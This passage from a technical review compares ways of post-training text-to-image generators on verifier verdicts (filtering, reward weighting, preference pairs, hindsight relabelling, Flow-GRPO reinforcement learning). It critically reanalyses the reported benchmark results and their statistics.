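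Training on unselected images doesn't always help. In Zhang and colleagues' work, it led to a loss of fine detail. An experiment on verdicts therefore needs a control that trains on the same images without using the verdict. Otherwise, any effect of the extra training would be attributed to the verdict.

### Filtering against weighting on BAGEL

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), not the group behind Iterative Prompt Relabeling, included such a control in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*. They used BAGEL, a flow model with 14 billion weights that can write a plan in words before drawing. They collected about 3,500 prompts of kinds that often fail: relative positions, unusual orientations such as an upside-down chair, lettering, counts, and altered objects such as a mug without a handle. BAGEL produced about 100 plans and images for each prompt,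 357,300 in all.

The score was the probability that a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt. For rejection sampling, Chen and colleagues kept the 204,181 samples (57.1%) that scored at least 0.5. For reward-weighted regression, they used every sample, with β = 5. They ran each method for one round.

| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench (long prompts) | Lettering | Diversity |
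|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BAGEL with plan) | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, equal weights | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| Weighted image loss only | 0.80 | 83.60 | 0.077 | 0.144 |
| Weighted image and text loss | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

Rejection sampling did no better on GenEval than training on everything. Weighting both losses beat rejection sampling on every benchmark and measure in the comparison, though by only 0.001 in prompt alignment and in reasoning. Most text-to-image generators write no plan, so the results from weighting only the image loss are more relevant to them. That method had a smaller advantage over rejection sampling on GenEval, 0.02, and did slightly worse on DPG-Bench. Chen and colleagues give no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

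They conclude that the gains come from how the score is applied in training and not from filtering on it, but this is hard to reconcile with the scores they report. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, which is why they chose a threshold of 0.5. If 57.1% of the samples scored exactly 1 and the rest 0, weights of 148 and 1 would give the passing samples 99.5% of the total weight. Weighting and filtering would then train on nearly the same data, and the difference between lettering scores of 0.009 and 0.189 would be difficult to explain.

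More likely, the weighting worked as a stricter filter. The threshold treats a sample that scores 0.6 like one that scores 0.99, although the first may have a misspelt sign. Exponential weights favour the second, and more strongly if the scores are first spread out. Chen and colleagues normalise the scores across all samples before applying the exponential. If they divide by a standard deviation of, say, 0.4, a difference of 0.1 between two passing samples changes the weight by a factor of 3.5. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 would test this explanation, but they tried only 0.5. Their result shows that a lenient threshold can discard useful information in the score, but not whether weighting is better than a well-chosen threshold.

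Nearly all of the loss in diversity came from training on BAGEL's own output. The diversity score, which measures how much the images for one prompt differ from one another, whether or not they are correct, fell from 0.209 to 0.141 with weighting. Chen and colleagues attribute this fall to training only on generated samples and to favouring the successful ones. In the control, however, training on all samples with equal weights lowered the score to 0.143. Compared with the control, weighting lowered it by a further 0.002 and rejection sampling by a further 0.009. These figures cover a single round, and selection may reduce diversity more when a developer repeats it.

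The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of loss. In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues applied the same weighting to prompts built from GenEval's own templates. All of BAGEL's samples passed on 20.4% of those prompts, so there was little to learn from comparing them. On the prompts chosen for their difficulty, all samples passed only 4.7% of the time. Training on the difficult prompts gave 0.83 on GenEval and 0.189 on lettering, while training on the template prompts gave 0.82 and 0.006. The scores used as weights also need to vary between images. ImageReward, the learned reward model, gave most images similar scores, and using it as the weight produced only 0.80 on GenEval and 0.040 on lettering.

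### Training on pairs

Pairs also need contrast. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,000 pairs made in the common way, by generating several images for a prompt and taking the best and the worst. In many pairs, both images met exactly the same requirements. One image is still labeled as better, so training on such a pair teaches an accidental difference.

Their remedy is to build the contrast into the prompts. For "a dog to the left of a car", the model writes up to three altered versions. It may swap the objects ("a car to the left of a dog"), replace one ("a cat to the left of a car") or drop one. It then expands the original and the altered prompt together, adding the same background details to both, and draws one image from each. The two images should differ mainly in what was altered. The image from the original prompt is labeled as preferred and the other as rejected.

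Oh and colleagues then checked each pair with yes-or-no questions, scoring each question as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". They dropped a pair if the preferred image averaged below 0.6, or if the rejected image scored above zero on every question and so fit the original prompt. They obtained 20,000 pairs from about 25,000 prompts. One round took 20 hours on eight graphics cards, including less than two hours of training.

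They used Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and draws them as a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces from a fixed vocabulary. For such a model, the probability π of an image y can be computed directly, and the pair loss needs no frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid c)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid c)-\gamma\right)$$

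|y| is the number of tokens, β again scales the difference, and γ is a margin by which the preferred image should win. Oh and colleagues give tokens that belong to the named objects up to twice the weight of background tokens. They also add an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred image, which counters the tendency of pair losses to make both images less likely.

On GenEval, the score improved only when training included the imitation loss. Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters started at 0.796, scored 0.794 with the pair loss and object weights, and reached 0.831 when the imitation loss was added. On a benchmark of colours, shapes and textures, the pair loss alone raised the score from 0.418 to 0.776, and adding the imitation loss lowered it to 0.756. The gain on GenEval's position prompts is uncertain because the paper gives a final score of 0.83 but two different starting values, 0.78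 and 0.57.

Most of the improvement came without the check. The method reached 0.716 on colours, shapes and textures and 0.813 on GenEval without any filtering or selection of pairs. The contrast between the two prompts gave each image a rough label, much as a verdict would. The check mainly removed pairs in which an image did not follow its prompt.

Janus-Pro was its own judge in these experiments, so the loop had no outside verifier. The supplement to *OSPO* reports a test with an outside judge, the larger vision-language model InternVL3.5. The two judges gave the same answer to 87% of the questions, and to 80% of those about layout. Training on pairs filtered by the outside judge gave a GenEval score of 0.824, compared with 0.830 for self-judging. The supplement also reports GenEval scores of 0.830, 0.831 and 0.835 after one, two and three rounds, so nearly all of the gain came in the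 first round.

Training on preference pairs does not always work better than ordinary fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues replaced ordinary fine-tuning with preference optimisation in SELMA, the DSG score of Stable Diffusion 2 fell from 77.7% to 75.1%, though this was still higher than the 70.3% the model scored before any fine-tuning.

### Prompts on which every image fails

All these methods start from images that the generator has already drawn, so they cannot supply an example that is missing from the samples. Selection makes a dog on the left more frequent only if the generator sometimes draws one. In the formula for q above, an image that the original generator never draws has a probability of zero, and it stays at zero whatever its weight.

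If all 100 images of the dog and the car fail, rejection sampling has nothing to train on, and preference optimisation has no passing image to put in a pair. Reward-weighted regression gives the 100 failures equal weights, which don't favour the right arrangement. In a training set with many other prompts, these weights are too small to matter.

Drawing more images helps only if the success rate is above zero. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct image, a developer needs 14 samples when 20% of the images are correct, 149 when the rate is 2%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. Sun and colleagues write that the number of samples per prompt in DreamSync must be inversely proportional to the success rate, and they do not expect the method to improve a generator that never succeeds. A verifier that passes 10% of wrong images will pass at least one in a batch of eight failures 57% of the time,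 so the hardest prompts may contribute only wrong examples.

Success on other prompts can still carry over. A generator that learns "left" from cats and chairs may later draw its first dog to the left of a car, and the next round can then select that image. This may partly explain why more of DreamSync's prompts produced a qualifying image in each round. But the carry-over has limits. For the prompt "the eye of the planet Jupiter", Stable Diffusion XL drew a human eye. Each round of DreamSync added more of Jupiter's features to the picture, but after three rounds it still did not match the prompt.

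## Relabelling the images that fail

If all the images for a prompt fail, a filter has nothing to keep. Relabelling can still use these images by giving them captions that match what they show. Failures at other prompts may also supply the missing example. A failed attempt at "a dog to the right of a car" may show the dog on the left, for instance, so it can be used as an example for "a dog to the left of a car".

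### Learning from a missed shot

In reinforcement learning, a program rewarded only for complete success learns almost nothing until it first succeeds. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the remedy with the example of a hockey player whose shot passes the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further right.

The researchers tested the idea on a puzzle in which a program changes one digit at a time in a string of zeros and ones until the string matches a random target. The program receives a penalty for every move that does not reach the target. With 40 digits there are about a trillion strings, so a program that starts with random moves will practically never receive anything but penalties. To fix this, the researchers stored each attempt twice, once with its original target and once with the string it actually reached as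 the target. A standard learner solved the puzzle only up to 13 digits, and the same learner with relabelling solved it up to 50. The researchers also had a simulated robot arm push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target. Without relabelling, their learner solved none of the three tasks.

The method assumes that for any outcome, one can easily find a goal that the outcome satisfies. This is trivial in a simulation, because the program can read off exactly where the puck stopped and use that position as the new goal. For an image, a detector has to estimate what the picture shows, and it is sometimes wrong.

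Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied relabelling to language models in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. In their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, the model answers a question, a script checks the answer, and the instruction is rewritten to match the answer. The script in their experiments checked only whether the answer was correct, so the new instruction didn't include any information about what went wrong. They then trained the model on all the answers with ordinary supervised learning. They added a second loss that makes each answer less likely under the instructions of other examples, because the model might otherwise learn to give the same answer to every instruction.

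On 12 reasoning tasks, the method beat a baseline that imitates only the correct answers by an average of 32.6%. This compares relabelling with filtering, although the second loss may account for part of the difference. The method also beat PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, by 11.2%.

### Iterative Prompt Relabeling, line by line

Tianjun Zhang, the first author of that work, also co-wrote Iterative Prompt Relabeling, which Chen and colleagues introduced in December 2023 and published in 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The algorithm takes as input a list of prompts, a generator, the detector GLIPv2 and a number of rounds.

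Each round begins with the current generator drawing images for the prompts. For each image, GLIPv2 returns the names and boxes of the objects it finds, and the program compares their number with the prompt. If the number is right, the program compares the centres of the boxes and writes the relation it finds into the prompt. If the number is wrong, the new prompt lists the objects and leaves out their positions. The program also gives each image a weight λ, which is 1 if the image matched its original prompt and 0.5 if it did not. For the prompt "a dog to the left of a car", the training set might contain these examples:

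| What GLIPv2 finds | Text used in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One dog and one car, dog on the left | a dog to the left of a car | 1 |
| One dog and one car, dog on the right | a dog to the right of a car | 0.5 |
| Two dogs and one car | 2 dogs and 1 car | 0.5 |
| One car | 1 car | 0.5 |

The generator then trains on all the images with their new texts c′ᵢ. In the earlier notation, where ℓᵢ is the denoising loss on image i, the training loss is

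$$L_{\text{relabel}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\ell_i(\theta;\,x_i,c'_i)$$

The next round starts with the updated generator and the same prompts. Chen and colleagues present λ, the weight given to the relabelled images, as a compromise. A higher λ makes the generator learn more from its mistakes but moves it further from where it started. All relabelled images get the same weight however badly they failed, so a picture without a dog counts as much as one with the dog on the wrong side.

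### The experiment

Chen and colleagues took 100 prompts from VISOR, which tests the spatial relations left, right, above and below, and sampled 400 images per round. In each round, they trained the generator for three passes over the training data. They tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 2, which generate images 768 and 512 pixels wide, and Stable Diffusion XL. The table gives the percentage of images in which GLIPv2 found the right number of objects in the right positions.

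| Training | SD 2, 768 px, all weights | SD 2, 768 px, adapter | SD XL, adapter | SD 2, 512 px, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 | 18.75 | 27.00 | 17.00 |
| Relabelling only | 24.50 | 21.50 | 28.25 | – |
| Weighting only | 21.50 | 22.00 | 29.75 | 22.44 |
| Both, one round | 25.75 | 24.25 | 30.00 | 25.22 |
| Both, several rounds | 28.50 | 25.25 | 31.25 | 32.22 |

The full method scored highest in every setting. Relabelling alone helped more than weighting alone when all the model's weights were trained, but less with adapters. Further rounds added between 1.00 and 2.75 points in three of the settings and 7.00 in the fourth, the 512-pixel version, which Chen and colleagues trained with a learning rate ten times that of the 768-pixel version. More rounds also mean more training, and the ablation has no version trained for the same time on the first round's images, so it does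 not show how much of the gain came from fresh images and verdicts.

Relabelling also worked with feedback from ImageReward. Chen and colleagues added relabelling and further rounds to their training with ImageReward, and accuracy rose from 22.25% to 27.00% when they trained all the weights and from 24.00% to 26.00% when they used an adapter. In an earlier version of the paper, they also tested GLIGEN, a generator that can take objects' boxes as an extra input. They gave it GLIPv2's boxes during training but none during the test, and its accuracy rose from 14.00% to 20.00%.

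### How well the gain holds up

In the main experiment, GLIPv2 produced the new texts, the weights and the final scores, so a generator that had learned to draw objects in a way that GLIPv2 misreads would have scored well. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the results with two other models that process both images and text. The share of images judged correct rose from 49.5% for the original generator to 53.5% after training with LLaVA, an open model, as the judge, and from 9% to 19% with OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. But the two models' results for the original generator differ so much that at least one of them is a poor judge of positions.

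Accuracy on prompts that the generator had not trained on rose from 17.00% to 19.25% and was 18.75% after the third round. The main figures seem to come from the 100 training prompts, so the generator may have learned to arrange those particular pairs of objects without learning much about the word "left".

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. If a model gets a share a of n test images right before training and a share b afterwards, the standard error of the gain is

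$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{b(1-b)}{n}}$$

and the range from about two standard errors below the gain to two above it will contain the true value in 95% of cases. The next table applies this formula. The sample sizes are inferences from the decimals. For example, 17.00%, 22.44%, 25.22% and 32.22% are all whole numbers of images out of 900, and for the two vision-language models the table assumes the smallest sample that fits.

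| Comparison | Images per test | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2, 512 px, all weights | 900 | 15.2 | 11.3 to 19.1 |
| SD 2, 768 px, all weights | 400 | 9.8 | 3.9 to 15.6 |
| SD 2, 768 px, adapter | 400 | 6.5 | 0.8 to 12.2 |
| SD XL, adapter | 400 | 4.3 | −2.0 to 10.5 |
| Unseen prompts, highest value | 400 | 2.3 | −3.1 to 7.6 |
| Judged by GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 10.0 | 0.5 to 19.5 |
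| Judged by LLaVA | 200 | 4.0 | −5.8 to 13.8 |

By this measure, Stable Diffusion 2's gains on the main test are real, but its gain on unseen prompts may be zero. The formula treats every image as independent, but images for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and a second training run might have given different results, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Most differences between neighbouring rows of the ablation could also easily be due to chance.

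The earlier version of the paper gives separate figures for object counts and positions. The original Stable Diffusion 2 drew the right number of objects in 187 of 400 images (46.75%), and 75 of those also had the right position. After the full training with all weights free, the numbers were 235 and 114. Among images with the right number of objects, the share with the right position therefore rose from 40% to 49%, and about half of the total gain came from drawing the right number of objects more often. For Stable Diffusion XL, that share rose only from 53% to 54%, so nearly all of the gain came from drawing the right number of objects more often. Its accuracy on left and right rose from 25.00% to 36.25%, while its accuracy on above and below slipped from 28.33% to 27.92%.

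The relabelling rule makes this result likely. It gives images with the wrong number of objects texts such as "2 cats and 1 dog", which don't mention position. If the training images resembled the test images, more than half of the first round's images had the wrong number of objects, and only about 112 of 400 would have been relabelled with a spatial relation.

The weighting-only baseline is weaker than it looks. As Chen and colleagues describe it, it uses the same weights without changing any text, so each failed image enters training at half weight with a prompt it does not match. With 75 correct images and 325 failures, the failures hold 68% of the total weight, and a generator that learned this training set perfectly would get only 32% of its images right. None of the variants in the ablation gives the failures zero weight, as rejection sampling would. The experiment therefore shows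 that correcting a false text is better than training on it, but not whether relabelling the failures is better than discarding them.

The full method also reduced image quality somewhat. For the 768-pixel version of Stable Diffusion 2 with all weights trained, weighting alone raised the CLIP score from 25.75 to 26.67, while the full method raised it only to 25.87. In the text, Chen and colleagues write that the full method blurs the images but places the objects better, and that weighting alone keeps more detail. In the caption to the sample images, they write the opposite, that the full method has good fidelity and lower spatial accuracy. The measured accuracies, 28.50% for the full method and 21.50% for weighting alone, agree with the text. They also found that training adapters preserved more detail than training all the weights but improved accuracy less.

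### Why relabelling keeps more variety

Relabelling keeps the images that filtering would remove from training and gives them captions that match what they show. Suppose the generator draws 100 images for "a dog to the left of a car" and 100 for "a dog to the right of a car". For each prompt, 20 images are correct, 30 have the dog on the wrong side, and 50 have the wrong objects. Filtering leaves 20 examples of a dog to the left of a car. Relabelling gives 50, because it adds the 30 images from the other prompt that have the dog on the left. The 100 images with the wrong objects also stay in training, with their own new captions.

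To put this generally, let p(x) be the distribution of all the images drawn in a round, over all prompts together, and let r(x) be the text that the detector's findings produce for image x. With equal weights, a generator that learned the relabelled data perfectly would draw, for a text c′,

$$q(x\mid c')=\frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=c']}{\sum_{y}p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(y)=c']}$$

where the bold 1 is one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. If we average these distributions over the texts, each in proportion to its frequency in the training set, we get p(x) back. No kind of image has disappeared, and only the texts have moved. Relabelling therefore also keeps the small or half-hidden dogs that a strict filter tends to remove, even if their texts may be wrong. The weight of 0.5 in Iterative Prompt Relabeling makes failed images rarer but does not remove them.

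The argument covers a single round. Chen and colleagues reuse the same prompts each round, so the generator draws "2 dogs and 1 car" again only if it repeats that mistake. As it improves, its images for the 100 prompts and the next training set still become more uniform, though more slowly than they would without relabelling.

Experiments with captioning models also suggest that new captions help preserve variety. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own images for ten rounds, using 1,000 captions from COCO. When they kept the captions fixed, the variety of the images, measured by the spread of their CLIP representations, fell four times as fast as in training on real photographs. Over the same rounds, the images matched their captions increasingly well, partly because the generator stopped drawing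 background details that the captions did not mention.

They then had BLIP-2, a captioning model that stayed fixed, write new captions for the images in each round, which reduced the damage compared with leaving the captions unchanged. The captioner has to stay fixed for this to work reliably, because adding a second model that also trains on the generated data can make the collapse worse. Hu and colleagues did not compare relabelling with filtering, so the claim that relabelling preserves more variety still rests mainly on the argument above.

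### Wrong labels teach wrong meanings

Under the formula for q, the generator learns to draw the images that the detector labels with a given text. If the detector regularly misses a cup at the back, pictures of six cups are labelled "5 cups" for training. A generator that learns these labels well will draw one cup too many, and the same detector will miss the extra cup and mark the count as correct.

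When a filter fails a correct image, training only loses one example, but relabelling puts that image into training with a false text. In the earlier example, the filter kept 26 images, and 8 of them (31%) have false texts. Relabelling uses all 100 images. The 8 wrong images that passed still have false texts, and so do the 2 correct images that failed. If the detector also misdescribes a tenth of the other 72, about 17 of the 100 texts are false. This is a smaller share than in the filtered set, but the errors affect many different words, including some that the generator handled correctly before training.

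This may be why Chen and colleagues' method gained less at the higher of their two confidence thresholds, where the detector misses more real objects. The new texts then omit plainly visible objects, and the generator learns that an image matching "1 car" may also contain a dog.

One remedy is to give uncertain words less weight. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) examines captions in which a vision-language model names objects that are not in the image. It finds that the model's confidence helps distinguish these errors from correct descriptions, and proposes weighting each word in a caption by this confidence during training. In relabelling, a low-confidence "to the left of" would count for little, while "dog" and "car" would keep their full weight.

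Training on failures can also make a model stop responding to a word. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes this in a vision-language model, not a generator, that learned from its own failures. Before training, the model chose correctly for 83.2% of the groups of images and captions about left and right, but this fell to an average of 50.3% across five training runs. In a related test with two opposite captions, the original model chose a different image for each caption 77.2% of the time, and a trained one only 48.6% of the time. When the trained model chose different images, it was right 97.0% of the time, so it was often ignoring the difference between left and right rather than confusing them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had added their second loss to prevent this kind of failure. A generator trained on relabelled images may be at similar risk if most of the new texts don't mention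 positions.

### Newer methods use a critic's description

More recent methods replace the detector's fixed rules with a vision-language model that describes the error in words. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) uses the generator Flux to produce several images for each GenEval prompt, then selects pairs of a correct and an incorrect image. The language model Claude explains what is wrong with the incorrect image and how to improve it. About 10,000 of these examples are used to train the generator to produce a good image from a bad one and its explanation. Unlike relabelling, this method needs at least one correct image for each prompt.

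A critic can also rewrite the prompt, and the generator can learn to draw for the original prompt what it would have drawn for the rewritten one. The generator then also learns any unrelated details the critic added. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its critic expanded prompts, typically 10 words long, to between 22 and 25 words. In 59% to 74% of its revisions, the critic added a setting or lighting that the prompt had not requested. When the researchers told the critic to include sunset light in every revision, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images with sunsets rose from 2.2% to more than 80% by the fifth round, with little or no gain in fidelity to the prompt.

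Their solution, Hindsight Twins, uses the hindsight description as a point of comparison. For a failed image of a dog and a car, the critic writes a template with a gap, such as "A brown dog sits ___ a red car on a sunny street". Filling the gap with "to the left of" gives the corrected prompt r, and filling it with "to the right of" gives a description r̃ of the image as it is. The generators in this study are flow models, whose network predicts a velocity v, the direction from the image towards pure noise. For the original prompt c at noise level σ, the network trains towards the target

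$$v^{*}=v(c)+2\sigma\lambda\,\big[v(r)-v(\tilde r)\big]$$

where λ now sets the strength of the correction and a copy of the generator from the start of the round supplies the velocities on the right. The two descriptions share the brown dog and the sunny street, so these largely cancel, and the difference mainly reflects the side on which the dog sits. The factor 2σ makes the correction strongest at high noise levels, where the generator settles the layout. Because the text encoder lets a changed word affect its representation of the neighbouring words, the method also copies the encoder's output for the shared words from one description to the other. For images that pass, the target is just v(c), which holds the generator where it is.

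Li and colleagues trained on 400 prompts from GenEval2, a newer version of the benchmark, and tested on another 400. The score rose by 11.4 points for Qwen-Image, 11.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1.9 for FLUX.2-klein. FLUX.2-klein's gain grew to 7.9 points when they continued to twelve rounds. Iterative Prompt Relabeling had gained about two points on prompts outside its training set, but the generators and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The critic and the main judge are both versions of Qwen3-VL and may share some errors, so the researchers also used a judge from another family, InternVL3.5. Even with the critic that put a sunset into every revision, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images with sunsets stayed below 4%.

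## Reinforcement learning with the verdict as reward

Filtering, weighting and relabelling all use the verdict to build a training set. Reinforcement learning uses it as a reward and changes the generator's weights to raise the average reward. If the verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is the share of images that pass.

### The link to filtering

Write r(x, c) for the verdict on image x and prompt c. The average reward is

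$$J(\theta)=\sum_x p_\theta(x\mid c)\,r(x,c)$$

The verifier stays fixed, so the weights affect only p_θ. The gradient of p_θ equals p_θ times the gradient of log p_θ, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. Each image moves the weights in the direction that would make that image more probable, in proportion to its reward. With a verdict of 0 or 1, the failures drop out:

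$$\nabla_\theta J=P(\text{pass}\mid c)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\middle|\,\text{pass}\right]$$

The expectation on the right is the direction in which training on only the passing images moves the generator. In the dog-and-car example, the gradient is a fifth of the average over the 20 passing images, so one small step of reinforcement learning resembles one small step of filtering. After that step, reinforcement learning draws new images from the updated generator, whereas filtering usually trains for many steps on the same images.

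Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward lets failures contribute to the gradient too. With a baseline of 0.2, each pass counts 0.8 and each failure −0.2, so training pushes the generator away from the failures. The average gradient stays the same because the gradient of log p_θ averages to zero over the generator's own images. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) recommends subtracting a baseline because it makes the gradient estimate less noisy when the sample is limited, for example to 100 images. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

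For diffusion models, the link between reinforcement learning and filtering is only approximate. The derivation needs log p_θ(x | c), the log-probability of a finished image, which a diffusion model can't compute efficiently, so filtering uses the denoising loss instead. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that repeated fine-tuning on images above a reward threshold is a form of reward-weighted regression, and that for diffusion models it maximises the average reward only "very approximately".

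The same paper introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which avoids the problem by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. In the original sampler, each step draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution around the network's prediction, so the probability of a single step is easy to compute. *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the gradient as

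$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

If the finished image x₀ passes the detector, training makes every step that led to it more likely. The detector judges only the finished image, so the step that put a dog on the left and the step that blurred its fur receive the same credit.

The reward can be any number a program can compute from an image. To test its training code, *UniRL-Zero* rewarded a generator for images that compress to small JPEG files and, separately, for images that compress to large ones. The files got smaller in the first test and larger in the second.

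### Flow-GRPO step by step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought this kind of training to flow models. They trained a low-rank adapter on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each prompt, the generator draws a group of 24 images and the verifier scores them. The advantage of image i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group. The formula comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method for language models. The older algorithm PPO trains a second model to estimate the baseline, and GRPO replaces that model with the group's mean reward, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains.

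Suppose a group has four images of the dog and the car, and one passes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing image has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the three failures has −0.58. If one image in a group of 24 passes, its advantage is 4.80 and each failure has −0.21. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more influence than a common one.

If all the images in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 24 has a 62% chance (0.98²⁴) of containing no correct image. At a success rate of 20%, the chance is 0.5%. Easy prompts cause the same problem, because at a success rate of 98% all 24 images pass 62% of the time.

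Liu and colleagues reduced this waste with partial credit. For counts, the reward is one minus the relative error, so an image with six cups instead of five gets 0.8. For colours and positions, an image gets part of the reward for having the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. They also chose the mix of training prompts according to the generator's initial accuracy. For every seven prompts about positions, they used five about counts, three about two coloured objects, one about a single colour, one about a pair of objects and none about single objects.

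The next difficulty is that a flow model normally makes no random choices after it has drawn its starting noise. The same noise and prompt always lead to the same image, so the steps have no useful probabilities for training to raise. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step:

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

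Here t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, so Δt is negative. The network predicts the velocity v_θ, and σ_t sets the strength of the fresh noise ε. The expression x_t + (1−t)v_θ is the network's estimate of the noise mixed into the current image. The sampler removes a little more of that noise than it otherwise would and adds fresh noise in its place. With small enough steps, the images at each noise level follow the same distribution as they would without this change.

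With too little fresh noise, the sampler explored few alternatives and the reward rose slowly, while far too much degraded the images until they received no reward.

Each step now has a probability, as in DDPO, and training maximises the following quantity, averaged over images and steps:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

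ρ is the probability of the step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that drew the image. If ε is 0.2, making a good step more than 20% more likely brings no further benefit until the generator draws new images. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes this clipping and the KL penalty as the two mechanisms that keep GRPO stable. They limit different things. Clipping limits how far the generator moves between one batch of images and the next, and the penalty limits how far it moves from the original generator, p_ref, over the whole of training. For these random steps, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities that the two networks predict, so it is cheap to compute.

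Liu and colleagues also found that the training images do not need to be high quality. They generated these images in 10 steps and used the usual 40 only for testing. The 10-step images had shifted colours and blurred details, but comparing them within a group still showed which arrangements were right. Training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same reward.

### Gains, and what the KL penalty protects

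Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99 on positions, from 0.50 to 0.95 on counts, and from 0.52 to 0.86 on two coloured objects. Training took about 2,000 GPU hours, according to a figure Bhatnagar cites from the code's owner. He estimates that, on average, one image from the trained generator is about as good as the best of eight from the original, if a perfect picker chooses it.

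The GenEval detector supplied both the reward and the final score, and the training prompts followed GenEval's templates, although Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training set. Other tests suggest that the generator learned more than these templates. After training on prompts about 60 kinds of object, it scored 0.90 on prompts about 20 other kinds, up from 0.64 before training. After training on counts from two to four, its accuracy on counts of five and six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, its score for left, right, above and below rose from 0.285 to 0.545. Its score for numbers rose less, from 0.593 to 0.675, and its score for textures fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

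Gains are not always this large. In *UniRL-Zero*, GRPO with GenEval prompts raised a different generator's overall score only from 0.69 to 0.80, and its position accuracy only from 0.32 to 0.35. Training the generator together with a language model that first wrote a more detailed prompt raised the overall score to 0.85 and position accuracy to 0.50.

Liu and colleagues trained with and without the KL penalty on three tasks: GenEval, lettering, and PickScore, a learned reward model. They then measured image quality on a separate set of varied prompts. The table includes the DeQA score, which is lower for images with distortions or damaged textures.

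| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Score on the task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
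| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the generator reached the same GenEval score, but its images became much worse. The detector's rules did not penalize this loss of quality. With the penalty, quality stayed close to the original, though the aesthetic score still fell slightly and training took longer to reach the same reward. Liu and colleagues conclude from the training curves that the penalty does more than stopping early would.

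With PickScore as the reward, the quality scores rose even without the penalty, probably because they measure much the same thing as PickScore. But the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues say the penalty prevented this loss of variety, but they support the claim with sample images and don't measure diversity. They also report that some prompts still led to reward hacking with the penalty in place.

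For the lettering task, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts for signs with a given text. The reward is

$$r=\max\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right)$$

where N_e is the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the lettering in the image into the requested text, and N_ref is the length of that text. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.92 on 1,000 test prompts. Liu and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is an average of partial credit. A generator that always got one letter in ten wrong would score 0.90 without producing a single correct ten-letter sign.

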